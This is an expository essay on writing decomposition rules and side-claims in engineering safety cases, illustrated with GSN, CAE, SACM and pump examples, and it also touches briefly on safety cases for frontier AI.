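# Making the inference step in a safety argument explicit

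## Safety cases and the step from sub-claims to a parent claim

A safety case is a document that sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, reactors, medical devices and offshore platforms, and more recently for AI systems. The developer or operator usually writes the document, and independent assessors and regulators review it. The broader term "assurance case" is used when the argument is about security or reliability. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reports that new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can be approved for service. It also reports very little research on whether spending money on safety cases makes systems safer than spending it in other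 ways would.

Safety cases grew out of the nuclear industry of the 1950s. A series of disasters spread the practice in Britain, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough factory in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In the 1990s, two groups gave the argument an explicit structure and a way to draw it as a diagram, both drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York produced the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard produced Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A safety case can still be inadequate. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers.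 The method has since reached AI. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, cite a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems from their employer, the classification society DNV, which calls for an argument made of claims and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

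The top claim of a safety case is too broad for any single test or analysis to settle. The author therefore supports it with narrower claims, and those with still narrower ones, until each branch ends in a claim that a test report or an analysis can support directly. At each step, the claim being supported is the parent claim, and the narrower claims that support it are its sub-claims. The inference step is the move from the sub-claims to the parent claim.

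In Kelly's six-step method, which Hawkins summarises, the writer of a safety case states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states the basis for that strategy, and writes out the sub-claims it requires. The writer repeats these five steps for each sub-claim and takes the sixth, citing evidence, only when a claim is narrow enough to need no further division. Hawkins works through the first five steps for an insulin pump, starting with the top claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. He defines "pump" by reference to a particular design document and "routine use" by reference to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a legal and engineering standard under which a developer must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

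### The parts of one split

The result can be drawn as a diagram with the parent claim about the pump in a box at the top. Lines run down from it to three boxes, one for each hazard in the developer's hazard log. The first box contains the claim that the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum) is as low as reasonably practicable. The second contains the same claim for hyperglycaemia (blood sugar above the safe maximum), and the third for infection. Below each of these three boxes is a circle that refers to a document, such as a fault analysis or a set of test results.

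The three boxes are the sub-claims, and the circles are the evidence. The argument also depends on two statements that are not in any of the boxes or circles.

A decomposition is a step in which the author divides the parent claim along some dimension. The decomposition rule states what the author divides and how. For the pump, it would read, "Divide the pump's risk by hazard, and write one claim for each hazard in the log." Someone who had only the parent claim, this rule and the log could write the three sub-claims without having seen them. The author could instead divide by component or phase of use, which would give a different set of sub-claims.

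The side-claim asserts that the division into sub-claims is sufficient. For the pump, this means that the log must contain every credible hazard and that the measures against one hazard must not undo the measures against another. The second condition is easy to overlook. A design change that makes the pump deliver less insulin lowers the risk of hypoglycaemia but raises the risk of hyperglycaemia, so the claims must all hold for the same pump at the same settings.

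The side-claim needs different evidence from the sub-claims. Even flawless tests on hypoglycaemia would not show whether the log should have had a fourth entry, perhaps for electric shock. To judge that, a reviewer would need evidence about how the developer searched for hazards and who took part.

### Toulmin's model and the place of the warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin distinguished six elements in the arguments people make in courts and laboratories, where conclusions are seldom strictly proved. The table applies these elements to the pump.

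| Element | Role | In the pump argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Grounds (also "data") | The facts that support the claim | The risk from each of the three hazards is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Warrant | The general reason for moving from grounds to claim | A device is adequately safe if the risk from every credible hazard is as low as reasonably practicable |
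| Backing | Support for the warrant | The official guidance that sets this standard |
| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "Very probably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim may fail | The pump has a hazard that the log omits |

The warrant belongs to the inference step, shown by the lines between the three lower boxes and the upper one. An argument with several levels needs a warrant at every level because, as Hawkins notes, the conclusion of one step can be data for the next.

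A warrant is similar to a decomposition rule and to a side-claim, but the three have different roles. The warrant for the pump is a general reason that would work equally well for a ventilator. The side-claim is about this pump and this log, and it must be true for the warrant to apply here. The decomposition rule only specifies which sub-claims to write. For example, "Argue over all hazards in the log" is a clear rule, but it gives no reason to think that the log is complete.

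What counts as a good warrant also depends on the field. McGeorge and Glomsrud recall Toulmin's distinction between the features of argument that hold in every field and those that vary by field, and they point out that assuring a ship's autonomous navigation system is quite different from assuring its hull. Both arguments can use the six-part layout, but a metallurgist's reasons for trusting a steel plate don't apply to the navigation system.

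### Deductive steps, inductive steps and defeaters

In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the sub-claims and the side-claim are true. The pump argument is deductive if "adequately safe" means that the risk from every credible hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, and the side-claim states that the three hazards in the log are the only credible ones.

In an inductive step, the sub-claims make the parent claim more credible without guaranteeing it. For example, a thousand hours of trouble-free trials would support the claim that the pump is safe, but the pump could still fail in the next hour.

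Hawkins regards safety arguments as mostly inductive, whereas *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto of a newer framework for assurance cases, calls for every reasoning step to become deductive eventually. The manifesto accepts that early drafts will fall short. In the meantime, it suggests that the person writing the safety case add a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", with no evidence under it. The step is then deductive in form, and the diagram shows the doubt about it as a separate, unsupported claim.

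A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference step. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a patient coming to harm while using the pump exactly as the guide instructs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the conclusion that doesn't show it to be false. Suppose the developer compiled the hazard log before adding a wireless remote control to the design. The pump may still be safe, and all three sub-claims may still be true, but the argument no longer gives good reason to believe the parent claim. Defeaters of a split are usually undercutting, and they are harder to notice than rebutting ones because no accident or failed test draws attention to them.

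In the Assurance 2.0 framework, a defeater may target the argument as well as the claims and the evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the arguments in an Assurance 2.0 case as bridging rules that connect what the author knows or assumes to the claim under investigation, with side-claims as additional justification. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. One field holds the reason for raising the defeater, such as an unsupported inference step, and the reason for dismissing it if somebody later does, so that a reviewer can check the dismissal too.

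Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the team must either refute a defeater or sustain it and change the argument or the AI system. Until the team does one or the other, the claim that the defeater affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. An unresolved doubt about the first split therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, however good the test results are lower down.

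### How the notations record the step

Authors once wrote safety arguments entirely in prose. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports that the language was often ambiguous, that cross-references broke up the argument, and that nothing ensured the developer and the regulator understood it in the same way. Diagrams helped with all three problems, but types of diagram differ in how much they require an author to write about the inference itself.

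In GSN, authors draw claims, called "goals", as rectangles and references to evidence, called "solutions", as circles. Between a goal and its sub-goals, an author may add a parallelogram, called a "strategy", to describe the inference. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) shows the same three goals with and without a strategy, and takes both diagrams to mean that the truth of the sub-goals is sufficient to establish the parent. An author who omits the strategy therefore still asserts that the sub-goals are sufficient, but does not explain why.

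The strategy node also matters because an author can attach other notes to it. One is a "justification", a statement of rationale. In the standard's example, the justification for one way of apportioning safety requirements is that an industry standard permits it, which is backing in Toulmin's terms. Another is an "assumption". In the example, the strategy is to argue by the elimination of all hazards, and the assumption is that the developer has identified all the credible ones. This is half of the pump's side-claim, almost word for word. But the standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so a side-claim in this form is visible to the reviewer but has no supporting argument. An author who wants to support it can use an assurance claim point, which links a spot in the main argument to a separate argument for confidence there.

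CAE puts an argument node between a claim and its support. The examples in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* are short, such as "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Adelard calls the node optional but often good practice, and permits a direct link where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. The safety case's author has to judge when that is so, which is awkward because a split into sub-claims that leaves something out will generally look straightforward to the person who made it.

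The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium. It gives software tools a common format for storing and exchanging assurance cases, including those drawn in GSN or CAE, and it represents each inference as a separate object. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* defines an "asserted inference" as a record of the inference that a user declares to exist between premises and a conclusion, and adds that the declaration is itself an assertion. The user is therefore responsible for the inference as well as for the claims it connects. A second element, "argument reasoning", can hold an explanation of the inference, but OMG's wording makes the explanation optional.

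This difference from GSN complicates automatic conversion between the two. Wei and colleagues could translate most GSN elements directly, but strategies took extra work because a GSN strategy is a node in the chain between goals, while argument reasoning is a note attached to a link. Their program has to find the goal above the strategy and the goals below it, create an asserted inference between them, and turn the strategy's text into the explanation, but it cannot recover a reason that the author never wrote down.

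How an explanation attaches to an inference is still not fully settled. In *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, an open issue filed for the Linux Foundation, Wheeler objects that diagrams joining the two elements do not correspond to anything definite in the underlying model. Proposed text for OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* would go much further than the present standard by letting an author mark an inference as deductive, inductive or rule-based. An author who marks it as rule-based would have to cite at least one rule.

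The reference for vocabulary is the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series. Its part on assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an inference as a reasoning step from a list of claims, the premises, to a further claim within a stated context. It lists the validity of the inference first among sources of uncertainty, ahead of the context and the evidence. It uses "valid" somewhat inconsistently. A note gives the logician's definition of a valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the guidance later refers to a degree of validity, which makes sense only for inductive steps.

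According to McGeorge and Glomsrud's summary of the series, confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on the validity of the inference, and a justification expresses that validity. In their own GSN diagrams, the justification records why the author considers the strategy valid in the circumstances. They add that without a stated justification, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined".

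## Why the rule should be stated

A safety argument can be sound even if its author leaves out the decomposition rule. The reasons for stating the rule mostly concern later readers. A reviewer can test an inference only if the author has stated it, and the listed sub-claims can all be true even if one is missing. Reviewers can also tie their doubts to a stated rule. When the system changes, engineers can use the rule to work out which sub-claims they must derive again. Some people object to these reasons, and those who accept them all still disagree about how strong the stated inference should be.

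### Testing an inference

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares a GSN strategy to the note a mathematician writes between two lines of working. In its example, the note "divide both sides by y" comes between 3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y and 3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17. The group explains that a reader can use the note to check that the writer has applied the step correctly.

The check is worth making because division by y is valid only if y is not zero, and the example does not include that condition. If y is zero, the first equation holds for every value of x, but the second holds only when x is 3.4. The note states the rule clearly, and the missing condition is the rule's side-claim. A reader with only the two equations might also find the problem, but would first have to work out what the writer had done.

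The group says that people who regularly review safety cases have trouble making out what the argument is, and it calls their efforts to work it out "industrial archaeology". Whole rounds of comments can then be about presentation. Authors usually know the system better than reviewers do, so they skip steps in the reasoning that seem obvious to them. The group recommends that reviewers look for unexplained inferences before they criticise the argument, partly because an argument may look weak when its author has only expressed it badly.

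The same problem has appeared in safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Even if the evidence is good, a reviewer who doubts that it is enough has no stated reasoning to examine, and can only accept the evidence or ask for more.

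Many steps look too simple to need explanation. As with CAE, Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* lets authors skip the strategy in such cases. The SCSC group also allows this, although it insists that, logically, there is always a strategy.

This permission is reasonable for the rule, but it should not extend to the side-claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) treats the two separately in an insulin pump example. It describes arguing over hazards as a widely accepted strategy whose defence is simple to write. It gives the completeness of the hazard list its own defence, because an omitted hazard might invalidate the claim that the pump is safe.

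Even a split that is complete by definition can leave it unclear where some cases belong. Later in the same argument, Hawkins and colleagues divide the risk of excess insulin during a mealtime dose into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not. Every infusion must fall into one of these two classes, and they suggest that the argument's author might simply point out the tautology. But some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and it is unclear whether an infusion counts as commanded if an attacker sends the instruction over that link. Unless the definition settles this, the engineers working on each sub-claim may assume that the others have dealt with it.

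### Completeness

Tests of the pump's sub-claims cannot reveal a hazard missing from the log, and two published versions of the example differ on which hazards belong there. The 2011 version lists five: hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. When Hawkins returned to the example in 2025, he began with three hazards and added allergic reaction as a lesson from operating earlier pumps, but the resulting four do not include electric shock. Both pumps are hypothetical and simplified for teaching, so this is hardly an error. But a reader could thoroughly check all four claims in the later version without noticing that the earlier version had a fifth.

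In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum compare two arguments. In one, the system is safe because the developers have mitigated all identified hazards, and in the other, it is safe because pigs can fly. Both consist of a premise and a conclusion, but the first seems better because the reader supplies a reason that connects hazards with safety. The reader's reason may be better than the author's, for instance if the reader takes "all identified hazards" to mean "all hazards".

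*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an engineer who argues that some element of an aircraft is safe in each of its operating modes (in the air, on the ground and in transition between them). The argument also needs the assumption that there are no other modes. Rushby sees little logical difference between this assumption and the other sub-claims, since the parent claim depends on the truth of all of them.

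For frontier AI, it is harder to support the claim that a list is complete. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which they divide by identified hazardous events. Their two examples are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that it is currently unclear which events developers should identify. An author who adopted their strategy would have a clear rule, but for now could offer little support for its side-claim.

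### Carroll's regress

If the three operating modes are not enough without a premise about completeness, why should that premise be the last? Lewis Carroll raised the general problem in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he declines to conclude that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a third statement, that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth statement, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and then another, without end.

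A common reading of the dialogue is that a rule of logic differs from a premise. People reason by following the rule, and they must still follow it even after adding it to the list of premises. Writing down a decomposition rule and its side-claim might therefore seem pointless too.

But "these are the only operating modes" is a statement about an aircraft, and an engineer could show that it was false by finding another mode, such as floating after an emergency landing on water. The statement that Achilles wants to add could not be false, whatever an inspection of the triangle showed. Once the author has stated the facts about the system on which the step depends, all that remains is an inference such as "if every item on the list is safe, and the list is complete, then there are no unsafe items". The author can stop there, because nobody who understands the words will dispute it.

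An inductive step includes a judgement that the stated facts support the conclusion strongly enough, and stating more facts does not remove the need for that judgement.

### Where doubts attach

In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby construct an argument that a software testing process is sound, using three sub-claims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether outcomes are correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers tested the actual software. They add a side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process, and they want evidence for it similar to a hazard analysis.

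The main virtue of the side-claim is that it is easy to challenge. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which testing may mislead. Three correspond roughly to Bloomfield and Rushby's sub-claims. The others are badly defined test cases, tests that cover too little of the software, and results corrupted between collection and analysis. A reviewer with this list could object to a specific sentence in the argument, and the author would have to add the other threats to the argument or explain why its existing claims already cover them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that a properly developed theory of testing would have several more sub-claims.

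In their example of reliability testing, an analyst makes such a revision. The analyst first cites a test report as direct support for a claim about how often the system fails when called upon. The analyst then separates the fact that the system passed N tests, which the report establishes, from the inference to the reliability claim. That inference uses a statistical model, with a side-claim that the model is valid and correctly applied. With the fact written out by itself, the analyst can ask whether it might also be true of an unreliable system. It might, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore changes the claim about the test results to N successive demands without failure, and no other failures.

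A stated warrant is useful in the same way. Cassano and Maibaum describe an argument in which an expert judges that some evidence establishes a claim. The warrant is the expert's judgement, and the backing for it is the expert's credentials. A reviewer can ask whether the expert has usually been right and how the credentials were evaluated. Neither question is about the evidence, so a reviewer who saw only the evidence and the claim might not think to ask them.

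Writing all this out takes space and time. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who want a justification for every strategy, also warn from industrial experience that assurance cases easily become cluttered, overly rigorous and hard to maintain. They recommend including only argumentation in the argument, and citing established methods instead of reproducing them. The author then has to explain why a method suits the system, but can leave the method's details in its own document. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend developing a theory of sound testing outside the safety case, where experts can review it once and other projects can reuse it.

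Authors can save space in other ways. Hawkins advises developers to record only challenges that could genuinely threaten the argument, and to keep them in a separate view that readers can switch on when needed. For repetitive arguments, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes templates in which the author states a strategy once and supplies the particulars in a table. In its aircraft example, the strategy is to argue over each hazard to which a piece of software may contribute. The table has three hazards for the brake control software and two for the fuel control software, and the group advises the template's author to consider whether such differences need a justification.

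Leaving the rule out can cause clutter. Hawkins and colleagues argue that many safety cases sprawl because writers include anything that could possibly bear on safety. A decomposition rule provides a stricter test. If a claim does not follow from the rule, the writer should move it to another part of the argument or delete it.

### Changes to the system

Hawkins and colleagues divide the pump's risk of hypoglycaemia by delivery mode: basal infusion (the steady background dose), bolus infusion (the extra dose for a meal or a correction) and priming the pump. Suppose a later model has a fourth mode, which adjusts the dose automatically overnight. The three existing claims may all still be true, but an engineer who has the rule "write one claim for each delivery mode" can see that a fourth claim is needed. Without the rule, the engineer must guess whether the three claims were meant to cover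 every mode or were just three separate concerns.

The rule identifies missing claims, but it does not show whether the existing ones are still true. If the overnight mode shares control software with basal infusion, for example, changing that software would mean reviewing the old test results.

McGeorge and Glomsrud borrow contract-based design from computer science to limit how much of an argument engineers must revisit after a change. Under its contract, each component provides a stated guarantee as long as its surroundings satisfy stated assumptions. In their example, the argument for the whole system relies on an assumption about what one component will provide, and a separate module contains the argument that the component's guarantee satisfies this assumption. If engineers replace the component, they must assure the new one and re-examine the connecting module, but they can leave the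 system's argument alone. In the earlier scheme that McGeorge and Glomsrud adapted, the component's guarantee supported the system's guarantee directly, so engineers would have had to scrutinise the system's whole argument again. This saves work only if the stated assumption captures everything the system needs from the component.

A list of objectives with no stated rule can evidently work very well when engineers build similar systems by similar methods for decades, as in civil aviation. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and no explicit rationale for them. Yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had not traced any serious aircraft incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements.

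DO-178C allows developers to use alternative methods if they give a rationale for believing that the methods will satisfy the objectives. This is hard because the guidelines contain no explicit rationale for their own methods. Rushby tries to reconstruct the reasoning behind one section, on reviews of the software's high-level requirements. Some of its objectives fit an obvious strategy, which is to ensure that the software requirements correctly include everything in the system requirements and nothing else. The purpose of the other five objectives is less clear. Rushby suggests that some of them, such as the objective that the requirements be verifiable, increase confidence in the main ones. A developer who wants to replace a review with a new kind of automated analysis has to reconstruct this reasoning again, and may reach a different answer.

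### The dispute over deductive and inductive steps

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of an argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour. The fact that the vehicle is on a private road undercuts the inference. The group regards assurance arguments as generally inductive and notes that, in theory, someone can always find such a fact. It therefore advises reviewers to use judgement and avoid chasing an unattainable deductive argument.

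Bloomfield and Rushby's approach would handle the private road by adding a side-claim that the road has a speed limit below 80. They want reasoning steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". When an argument splits a claim over hazards or components, this requires evidence that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over the items, meaning that it holds for the whole if it holds for each item. Safety often fails to distribute, since two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

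When a step is deductive, any doubt must concern a particular sentence, either a sub-claim or the side-claim, rather than the inference itself. The author can then look for evidence about that sentence. Bloomfield and Rushby write that doubts then "have nowhere to hide". Reviewers can also search for defeaters systematically, by looking for circumstances in which all the sub-claims are true and the parent claim is false. Whenever they find some, the author has to strengthen the side-claim.

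However, the deductive form does not make the conclusion certain. Bloomfield and Rushby appeal to a standard called Natural Language Deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an approximation to a proof whose premises are only reasonable or plausible. If it is only plausible that the hazard log is complete, then it is only plausible that the pump is safe. The uncertainty has moved from the inference to the side-claim. One of their own examples shows the limits of the standard. They name two doubts about a method of eliciting probabilities from experts, say they are not sure these are the only ones, and add a claim for "other doubts", acknowledging that this makes the step inductive.

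Hawkins and colleagues believe inductive steps typically dominate safety arguments. They ask the author to write two linked arguments rather than convert these steps into deductive ones. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. Assurance claim points, of which there are three kinds, show which part of the safety argument each piece of the confidence argument supports. Authors draw each point in GSN as a named black rectangle on a link.

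| Position of the assurance claim point | What the author asserts there | Example from Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between a parent claim and its strategy or sub-claims | The sub-claims are a sufficient basis for the parent | Mitigating the credible hazards makes the pump adequately safe |
| Between the argument and its context | The context is appropriate and trustworthy | The list of credible hazards is complete and correct |
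| Between a claim and its evidence | The evidence is sufficient and trustworthy | Stress tests show that a component can tolerate the defined forces |

At each point, the author has to convince a sceptic that the assertion has grounds, that the author has identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are small enough to accept. Hawkins and colleagues call these uncertainties "assurance deficits". To justify accepting a deficit in an inference, the author argues that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument does not depend heavily on that point, or both.

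This arrangement keeps the main argument short and suits doubts that nobody can settle before a system enters service. Hawkins's later method addresses a possibly incomplete hazard log with a confidence argument about how the developers searched for hazards and an operational argument about how users will report new ones. A deductive step has no obvious place for the operational argument, because a plan to discover missing hazards later does not show that the log is complete now.

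The drawback is that an author may never write the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it may be impractical to defend every assertion in a large case, and suggest prioritizing those that bear on the most significant arguments for risk reduction. Reviewers also lack a clear way to decide whether an inductive step is strong enough. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed approach to assessing inductive arguments, whereas logic provides a criterion for deductive ones. He also considers Toulmin's continuing influence unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and in Rushby's view his model does not keep reasoning separate from subject matter, as logic requires. Hawkins, by contrast, holds that notations built on Toulmin's work already provide everything an author needs.

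McGeorge and Glomsrud take a position between the two. They argue that a separate confidence argument is unnecessary if readers have good reason to trust the premises and the justification for each strategy.

The competing approaches require much the same work when a claim is split into sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby would make the completeness of the pump's hazard log a side-claim and look for evidence about the hazard analysis. Hawkins would put an assurance claim point on the log and cite the same analysis. The difference matters most when evidence is missing, because an unsupported side-claim remains visible in the main argument, while an inference without an assurance claim point looks like any other line in the diagram. This favours the deductive convention for decompositions. The convention is less useful when an author infers future reliability from past trials, because a side-claim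 strong enough to make that step deductive would do little more than restate the inference.

A deductive layout may also impress readers more than it should. In "Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?" (2015), Patrick Graydon, one of Hawkins's co-authors in 2011, questioned whether writing assurance arguments in formal logic would improve them enough to be worthwhile. He also warned that it might limit the audience to people who can read the logic, which would be a serious loss if it excluded the people who know the system best. A program can check that the conclusion follows from the premises but not that the hazard log is complete, and a reader may assume it has checked both.

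Graydon's criticism is aimed at formal logic, but an author can state a decomposition rule and its side-claim in two sentences of ordinary English. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for explanations in natural language. Still, labeling a step "deductive" in plain English can give it the same unearned authority, so a reviewer should check the label.

### Evidence from practice

The support for stating the rule is largely reasoning, worked examples and professional experience. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their "preliminary experience", separate confidence arguments made the safety argument clearer and smaller, but they give no measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby report using the ideas behind Assurance 2.0 "with some success" to train several groups of engineers and managers, and in research projects with regulators and industry, but they left evaluation of the approach to future work.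 The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's account of reviewers' difficulties comes from people who regularly review safety cases, so it is good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

None of these reports establishes that reviewers find more missing sub-claims when the author states the rule. People who try a new method may also take more care than usual, and that care could explain a clearer argument. A direct test would give a safety case with known omissions to two similar groups of reviewers. One group's copy would include the written rules and side-claims, and the other's would not. The experimenters would count the omissions each group found and the hours it took. They should also record how often reviewers approved a faulty step, since a well-worded rule might persuade some readers that somebody had already checked the step.

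## How to write the rule and the claim that the split is sufficient

An author can write a decomposition in six steps: fix the parent claim, choose the dimension to divide, state the rule, derive the sub-claims from it, write the side-claim, and check that the sub-claims and the side-claim together entail the parent. These steps expand the middle of Kelly's method, where the writer chooses a strategy and states its basis. The order matters because an author who writes the sub-claims first can always find a rule that fits them, even if one is missing.

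The finished step should have this form:

C1 and C2 and … and Cn and S together imply P.

P is the parent claim, C1 to Cn are the sub-claims, and S is the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, derive the schema from the statement that if S is true, then C1 to Cn together imply P. This is logically equivalent to saying that S and C1 to Cn together imply P, so a false side-claim is as damaging as a false sub-claim. They keep S separate because its purpose is to make the sub-claims sufficient.

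Each "and" commits the author to supporting one more claim. Bloomfield and Rushby write "imply" as material implication, which is true whenever the conclusion is true, whatever the premises are. If a pump is safe, then "the casing is blue" materially implies that the pump is safe. The author therefore also needs a reason why P could not be false while all the other claims are true. In an Assurance 2.0 case, that reason goes in a written justification attached to the step.

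According to *Assurance 2.0*, people sometimes took the lines between claims in early assurance cases to mean only that the case for the parent claim was divided into smaller cases, as a book is divided into chapters. A reviewer of such a diagram cannot object that the sub-claims fail to establish the parent, because nobody has claimed that they do.

### The six steps for an infusion pump

A hypothetical hospital pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. A doctor writes a prescription, and a nurse enters it into the pump. The parent claim is that the drug delivered does not seriously harm the patient.

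To make this claim precise, the author has to define its object, property and setting. The object is the drug delivered, so the claim does not cover injuries such as a patient tripping over the power cable. The property is that the drug causes no serious harm, where serious harm might mean any injury that requires treatment. The setting is an adult ward with trained nurses and prescriptions that are appropriate for the patient. Prescribing errors are therefore covered by a separate argument. Without the condition on prescriptions, the parent claim could be false because a doctor prescribed a harmful dose, even if the pump delivered that dose perfectly.

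*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when an author skips this step. An electrician has installed a light, and the author divides the claim that it is OK into claims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A critic objects that the bulb may work now but wear out soon. The split covers every part of the light, but the author did not decide beforehand whether "OK" meant that the light works today or that it will keep working.

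The next step is to choose a dimension, which McGeorge and Glomsrud describe as a choice among options. In the infusion pump argument, the writer could divide by component (motor, sensor, software) or by phase of use (loading, programming, infusing, disconnecting). The writer divides by difference instead, because if the prescription is appropriate, serious harm from the drug has to come from some difference between what the doctor prescribed and what the patient received.

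The rule is "Write one claim for every way in which delivery can differ from the prescription." It specifies what to look for and how many claims to write. A colleague who knew how hospitals use pumps could start deriving sub-claims from it immediately. "Argue over drug delivery" would be much less useful because it names a topic but not how to divide it.

The author derives five sub-claims from this rule. The numerical limits are invented, and a real author would have to base them on the drug.

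| Short name | Sub-claim |
|---|---|
| Right drug | The patient receives the drug named in the prescription |
| Not too much | The dose is at most 10 per cent above the prescribed dose |
| Not too little | The dose is at most 10 per cent below the prescribed dose |
| Right time | Each dose starts within 30 minutes of the prescribed time |
| Right patient | The drug goes to the patient named in the prescription |

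The first side-claim is that the list is complete, so delivery cannot differ from the prescription in any other way. The second is that small deviations, within the limits in the table, do not combine into serious harm. A pump that delivers 9 per cent too much and starts the next dose 25 minutes early satisfies every sub-claim, but the drug level in the patient's blood may rise higher than either deviation alone would raise it. The author should write the two side-claims separately because they need different evidence. A pharmacologist could assess the combined effect of small deviations without knowing whether the list is complete.

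To check the entailment, the author supposes that all the sub-claims and side-claims are true but the parent is false, and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the drug seriously harmed the patient. The prescription was appropriate, so the harm came from a difference between delivery and prescription. The list is complete, so that difference was of one or more of the five kinds. If the sub-claims are true, all such differences were within the limits. Differences within the limits do not cause serious harm, even in combination. This contradicts the supposition, so the step is deductive.

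However, the check would also succeed if the author deleted "right patient" from the table. The completeness side-claim would then be that the other four are the only ways delivery can differ, which is false, but the inference from it would still be valid. The entailment check shows that the author has written down everything the step depends on, but a reviewer has to test by other means whether the table is complete.

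The author must also keep the wording the same from one level to the next. Suppose the argument below "right drug" establishes only that the patient receives the drug named on the syringe label. This is weaker than what the parent step requires, because a pharmacist could have put the wrong label on the syringe. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many assurance arguments use words inconsistently in their claims, and are exploring the use of large language models to rewrite claims more systematically. In their software, one box in the diagram is both the conclusion of the lower step and a premise of the upper one, so the wording cannot change between them, but the support below the box may still establish only the weaker claim.

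### The five CAE blocks

Some steps in a safety case look like decompositions but are not. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived five standard steps, called CAE building blocks. Assurance 2.0 allows only these five, partly to spare authors what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "bewilderment of choice".

| Block | What the author does | Example for the infusion pump |
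|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides some aspect of the claim into parts | Divides safe delivery into the five claims above |
| Substitution | Replaces the claim with one about an equivalent object or property | Replaces a claim about the pumps on sale with one about the prototype |
| Concretion | Gives part of the claim a more precise definition | Replaces "serious harm" with "injury that requires treatment" |
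| Calculation | Computes or proves a value in the claim | Derives a dose of 50 ml from a rate of 25 ml an hour for two hours |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim that it directly supports | Cites a laboratory report for the claim that 500 test doses were within 10 per cent |

Concretions and substitutions are fairly easy to recognise because each has only one sub-claim, but they still need side-claims. For example, the substitution in the table works only if the pumps on sale match the prototype in every respect that affects delivery.

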